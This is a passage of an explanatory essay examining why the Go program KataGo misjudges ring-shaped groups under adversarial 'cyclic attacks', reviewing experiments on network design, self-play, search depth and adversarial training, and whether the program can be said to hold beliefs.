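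Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the weakness. The test shows that a network without convolutions can misjudge rings, but it doesn't rule out double counting. A transformer still has to identify which stones belong to a long, winding group, and it may do this by joining smaller pieces over several layers. If it adds the pieces' liberties without correcting for overlaps, it will overcount too. The result also didn't contradict any prediction by Wu, who had written beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

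A second experiment suggests that the design does make a difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained two 10-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One network used only convolutional blocks, and the other had three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones. Both then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions with a ring already on the board.

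| Network | Design | Training games | Losses to ring attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | convolutions | self-play | 97.3% at 4,096 visits |
| Tseng and colleagues | transformer | self-play | 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Ju and colleagues, first network | convolutions | human games | 70.4% from ring positions |
| Ju and colleagues, second network | mostly convolutions, some transformer blocks | human games | 23.9% from ring positions |

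The adversaries and starting positions differ, so only the two rates from Ju and colleagues are directly comparable. The two networks with those rates were trained on the same games, so the transformer blocks probably account for most of the gap.

Ju and colleagues also compared each network's ownership predictions with who ended up with the rings. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Ownership runs from −1 to 1, so a network that predicted zero everywhere, meaning "undecided", would have an error of 1. The convolutional network's much larger error means its predictions were often confident and wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such a network has no information about the ring.

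In July, the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformer models (KataGo, 2026). It describes these models as stronger than all its earlier ones and plans to use them for self-play in its main training run. Nobody appears to have published a test of how they judge ring-shaped groups.

### How self-play could preserve the error

With convolutions ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely candidate, though they also mention deep learning in general. They suggest that a program that plays only against itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

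This could happen in two ways. First, both copies share the blind spot, so if neither captures the ring, the result of the game confirms the error. Second, vulnerable rings may stay rare. A player who knew that rings were easy to capture would lure the opponent into making them, as the adversary does, but a program that thinks they are safe has no reason to. Self-play itself may therefore cause part of the rarity that Wu describes.

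Human games help separate these two effects. Strong human players know how to capture and defend rings, so the results of their games should usually reflect a ring's true status. But vulnerable rings are rare in human games too. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, trained on those games, still misjudged rings, so the error can arise without a blind spot shared by both players. A shortage of examples may be enough to cause it, although their network was much smaller than KataGo's and might have misjudged rings for a different reason.

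KataGo's later training also suggests that it misjudged rings because they were rare in its training games, since its predictions improved after more of its self-play games began with rings on the board. The evidence for rarity is therefore better than the evidence for any particular design or opponent as the cause. But rarity explains only why training didn't correct the fault, not what the network computes when it evaluates a ring.

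### What KataGo would be wrong about

Under each version of the double-counting hypothesis, the network misrepresents a different feature of the ring. If it double-counts literal liberties, it represents the ring as having more liberties than it has. If it double-counts fighting liberties, it represents the ring as taking more moves to capture than it would. If it double-counts eyes, it represents the ring as having two eyes when it has one or none. In all three cases, KataGo's confidence follows sensibly from a false premise.

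The network may instead have learned a loose association between well-connected, encircling shapes and survival. It might then represent that groups like this usually survive, which is true. KataGo's error would come next, when it treats this particular ring as safe. If the only fault were a blind spot that both players share in self-play, the network could even count the ring correctly and be right that a copy of itself would not capture it.

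A series of capturing races could distinguish several of these explanations. Researchers would set a ring with six liberties, more than the input features mark, against an enemy group without eyes, and add liberties to the enemy group one at a time. If the ring's owner moves first, it should win as long as the enemy group has no more than six liberties. The researchers would record the number at which the raw network's predicted winner changes, first with the ring cut and then with it closed. They would also have to ensure that capturing the inside group could not rescue the ring in time.

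| What the network does with the closed ring | When its verdict should change |
|---|---|
| counts its liberties correctly | when the enemy group has 7 |
| counts each liberty twice | when the enemy group has about 13 |
| counts one eye as two | never, because two eyes make the ring alive |
| associates the shape with survival | never, or at a number unrelated to the ring's liberties |

Testing KataGo on a ring with no eye and no prospect of one could separate the last two possibilities. Counting around this ring twice still gives zero eyes, so a network that double-counts eyes should judge it correctly, while a network that responds to the shape should still get it wrong.

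Researchers could also lengthen the ring without adding liberties. If the messages travel through a fixed number of layers, they complete fewer laps of a longer ring, so the overcount should shrink. If the error came from an association with closed shapes, there would be no reason to expect this. Repeating the tests with added approach moves, which the attacker must make before filling a liberty, would show whether the network is counting liberties or the moves needed to capture.

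Finding out why the error survived training would take a different experiment. Researchers could train one set of networks with rings at their natural frequency, but use a player that handles rings properly to correct the result of every game that a ring decides. They could train another set with many more rings and leave the self-play results uncorrected. If the corrected results were enough to remove the error, it survived because both sides in self-play misjudged rings in the same way, but if only the extra rings removed it, the network had seen too few of them.

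## Whether more search or more training corrects the error

Letting KataGo search longer on each move and training it on ring positions both make the cyclic attack succeed less often, but neither has stopped it. A longer search leaves the network unchanged, so when it saves a ring, it is unclear whether KataGo as a whole was wrong about the ring or only its network was. Training changes the network, but it may have taught the network a general idea of cyclic groups or only corrected its errors about the kinds of ring it trained on.

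### What a longer search achieves

Wang and colleagues tested the 2022 network with up to 10 million visits per move, while the adversary always used 600.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, since each covers only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many visits per move in its matches against professionals.

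Search contributed little to some of KataGo's wins. KataGo won nine of 50 games at a million visits, and Pelrine found that in five of them the adversary had already trapped the ring and could have forced a win. The adversary, which still predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, then let the ring escape. When Wang and colleagues let the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the winning move in all five positions, though one of them took 100,000 simulated visits. The adversary's win rates therefore fall as KataGo searches more partly because the adversary is bad at predicting an opponent that searches.

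Fixed positions avoid this problem. The team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary at 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. He chose positions with clear right and wrong moves, because in many positions a player can make a threat that only delays the decision. The researchers then let KataGo search each position for longer and noted which move it ranked first.

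| Visits | Move wins | Move loses | Move only delays the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

So search does help, at least against the earlier adversary. The finished adversary had trained against much longer searches and set deeper traps. In 25 sampled games that the earlier adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, it could capture the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 games that the finished adversary won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

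Two more moves can make a trap much harder to find. Suppose that at each of the attacker's turns, 5% of the search's visits go to the move that leads to the capture. Each additional move the attacker needs then multiplies the number of visits needed to find the capture by 20.

Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and had it search each one with a billion visits. It chose a losing move every time. These were hard cases, since KataGo had already failed them once, but a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

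An unlimited search would never make an error, because it could follow every line of play to the end of the game. To judge how much a realistic search helps, Tseng and colleagues measured how much search, counted in visits, each of several retrained networks needed to beat a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The networks needed more visits to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies.

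### Whether the network or the whole player is wrong

In an edited Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes search as a way to check whether promising moves work or whether the network misjudged them at first. On this description, the network makes the mistake, and the whole program, which includes search, may correct it.

For most of the games in this debate, it does not matter whether the error is attributed to the network or to the whole player. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% before and after the search, and KataGo leaves the ring undefended. If there is a false belief in those games, it belongs to the whole player and not only to the network. The cases are harder when the search overrides the network, as it seems to have done in eight of the ten positions at 500,000 visits.

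One could compare these cases to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and no longer believes they are. By analogy, the network's estimate is how the position looks to KataGo, and the search result is what KataGo believes. KataGo at 500,000 visits would then never have believed that those eight rings were safe.

KataGo's search averages the same network's estimates of later positions, so it can overturn the first estimate only by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly. This is more like checking a sum by redoing it in smaller steps than like using a ruler, which does not depend on the eye it corrects.

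What KataGo believes also depends on when during the search we ask. A user can stop the search early, and KataGo will play the best move it has found so far. After a handful of visits, that would usually mean leaving the ring alone. If a belief is whatever a player would act on at a given moment, KataGo believes the ring is safe when the search starts and stops believing it later, much as a person might say "for a second I thought it was safe". If a belief has to be the conclusion of the player's thinking, KataGo never believed the ring was safe.

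Dokic and Engel's version of success semantics favours the momentary belief, since they count the actions a belief would cause in other circumstances. Dennett's approach is based on what the player actually does, so it favours the conclusion. Neither theory was written with programs like KataGo in mind, and each is compatible with the other answer.

Dennett's approach makes KataGo's beliefs depend on the number of visits its user chooses. People also reach different conclusions when they have longer to think, so this isn't absurd. But in one of the ten positions, KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, a delaying move at 100,000 and a winning move again at 250,000. It would be odd to say that KataGo believed the ring was in danger at 50,000 visits, didn't at 100,000 and did again at 250,000. More likely, the top-ranked move is an imperfect guide to how the search rated the ring.

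The search's estimates for individual moves would be better evidence. If the search had detected the danger, its estimate for leaving the ring alone should have fallen sharply, while its estimate for the move that saves the ring stayed high. Wang and colleagues give only the top-ranked moves for these positions.

The error persists even after a search has found the danger, which is a stronger reason to locate it in the network. KataGo can reuse its search of a position that comes up again, but searching does not change the network's weights. In a new game with a similar ring, the network starts with the same mistaken estimate and the search has to find the danger again. A person who had worked out that a ring was in danger would normally be warier of the next one.

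KataGo therefore seems to have two things that we would call beliefs in a person: the network's lasting view of which kinds of group are safe, and the search's conclusion about the current position. Both are wrong when KataGo leaves a cyclic group to die, but only the network's view is wrong when the search finds a way to save it. This assumes that the network's view is about safety, which existing experiments have not established.

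During training, search results change the network itself, because the policy head is trained to predict them. This corrects an error only if the search finds the right move. In the volunteer-run training that produced the 2022 network, KataGo used 1,500 visits on the turns it searched fully and 250 on the rest. Most of the ten positions took 50,000 visits or more to solve. In positions like these, the search would usually have repeated the network's mistake, and training would have reinforced it.

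### Training on rings

From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began in the middle of a cyclic attack. Some of these positions were presumably close enough to the capture for a short search to find it. The original adversary's win rate then fell steadily. Against a 60-block network released in May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games when the network used 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 when it searched less.

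Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for the equivalent of 1,155 days on a single V100 processor, about half as long as its original training. After this, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later networks, training new adversaries from earlier ones.

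| Network | Ring training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Tseng and colleagues' final network | nine rounds against new adversaries | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

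Each row has a different adversary, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean KataGo was getting worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network did. A low win rate can just mean that nobody has found the best attack yet.

Between those two networks, in February 2024, Wu added positions to KataGo's training from the adversary that had beaten the December network. That adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits then dropped from 65% to 3%. He also added positions from the gift attack, whose win rate at 512 visits dropped from 91% to zero. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for the equivalent of only 293 more days on one V100 GPU, and it beat the May 2024 network. The new adversary used a larger, oblong ring.

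The final row comes from the team's own training, which started from the 2022 network. In each of the nine rounds, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Ring games made up a far larger share of this training than of KataGo's official training. The training also weakened the network's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final one.

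Over the nine rounds, training the defending networks to resist known attacks took 282 days of V100 computing, while training the adversaries to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think the resulting shortage of new attacks limited the defence, and that training on a large enough collection of them might make a Go program fully secure.

More search protected the final network better than it had protected the 2022 network. The team trained two further adversaries against the final network without using any of the intermediate networks. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of their games when the final network used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The original adversary had kept winning against the 2022 network as that network searched more.

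### A general concept or many repairs

The adversaries in all nine rounds captured rings, but they built them differently. The first-round adversary kept a small living group inside the ring and led KataGo to give the ring an eye. The second-round adversary made the inside group very large. Those from the fourth to sixth rounds claimed territory first and let KataGo invade it, so KataGo itself cut off the inside group. Those from the seventh and eighth rounds usually started ko fights inside the ring, and the ninth-round adversary built a small diamond of stones there.

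A human can defend against nearly all of these variations the same way, by capturing the inside group before losing the ring, but Tseng and colleagues' networks had to learn to resist each one separately. The networks retained the earlier defenses, since each network usually beat all the previous adversaries.

KataGo's official training gives similar evidence. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. It also beat all the other 18-block networks released from March 2023 until Wu added its positions to the training. The official run had included other rings since December 2022, but more than a year of training on them did not stop KataGo from losing to this one.

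After KataGo began training on this adversary's positions, the adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had. KataGo's earlier training on rings may have made the new kind easier to learn. But the adversary relied on one narrow shape, so its attack may also have been easier to learn to stop.

Wu replies that there are too many kinds of ring fight for training to cover. The ring may be large or small, with solid or loose connections, and with a big eye, a small one or none. The inside group may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing against an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. There may also be kos, another ring inside the first, or moves the attacker must make before filling a liberty. These features allow hundreds of combinations, even without counting liberties. In the Go Magic interview, Wu calls this a combinatorial explosion and says that,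 even after a great deal of training, the network will still misjudge some specific combination.

He also describes a case in which the usual rule for judging eyes fails. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it, usually because the stones around it are not connected. Players often judge that an eye is probably false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, however, the stones on either side of an apparently false eye may be connected through the rest of the ring. A ring with two such eyes is alive, and players call it a two-headed dragon.

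A player who relied on the usual rule would think this ring was dead, the opposite of KataGo's mistake in the cyclic attack. Training therefore has to make the network less confident that some rings are alive and more confident that others are, so lowering its estimate for every ring would not work.

The number of combinations cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary capturing races are just as varied and KataGo usually plays them very well. Wu also argues that too little of what KataGo learns from ordinary races carries over to races with rings, and that self-play produces too few rings to make up for this. This largely agrees with Tseng and colleagues. A person with a general concept of a group would know that a ring is captured like any other group, and could apply what they knew about ordinary races.

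An adversary's win rate is also a poor measure of how many kinds of ring KataGo misjudges. If the network judged 99 out of 100 kinds correctly, an adversary could still win most of its games by building the remaining kind each time. Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, which is compatible with losing 75% of games to an adversary trained to find the exceptions.

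A player can have a concept and still get some cases wrong. Professionals understand capturing races but still sometimes misread complicated ones. KataGo, however, loses rings that amateurs could save, which is evidence against its having a general concept. If it had one, its mistakes should become more common as the fights became harder to read, whereas if it had learned separate repairs, its mistakes should depend more on how much a ring differed from those in its training. The results from the nine rounds fit separate repairs better, since the new kinds of ring were no harder for people to handle.

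Researchers could test whether training generalizes to new kinds of rings by leaving one kind out, such as rings with a ko inside, and then measuring the network's errors on random examples of that kind. The examples should be random because an adversary would pick out the remaining mistakes. If the errors fell about as much as they did for the kinds in training, the network would have learned something general. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

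If a single faulty step made the network miscount every ring, repairing that step should improve its judgement of rings it had never seen. The network instead improved piecemeal, which suggests that training often left the original fault in place and that the network learned to compensate for it in particular cases. Wang and colleagues' comparison of networks fits this, since the ring-trained versions differed from the 2022 network mainly in the later layers. But the network may have had many unrelated weaknesses with rings rather than a single fault.

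### The networks of 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026, including the transformers it now supports, evaluate cyclic groups.

Wu says in an interview that KataGo now judges most of the old positions correctly. This is the closest thing to a report on its current state, but the published interview has no date, so it is hard to tell which networks he meant. He also says that the research problem remains unsolved, because no one knows how to make a network reliable in such positions.

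AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, switched to KataGo's strongest transformer in the summer of 2026. In its announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the company promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" with the same amount of search, but it gives no figures and does not mention cyclic groups. A transformer's loss to the cyclic attack in 2024 is also weak evidence about KataGo's new ones, because Tseng and colleagues trained that transformer separately.

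If a new network beat the existing adversaries, that would prove little, although the test would be easy to run. The original adversary had stopped winning by May 2023, and its successor had almost stopped by May 2024. In both cases, researchers then trained another adversary that beat the same network. A convincing test would need an adversary trained against the new network.
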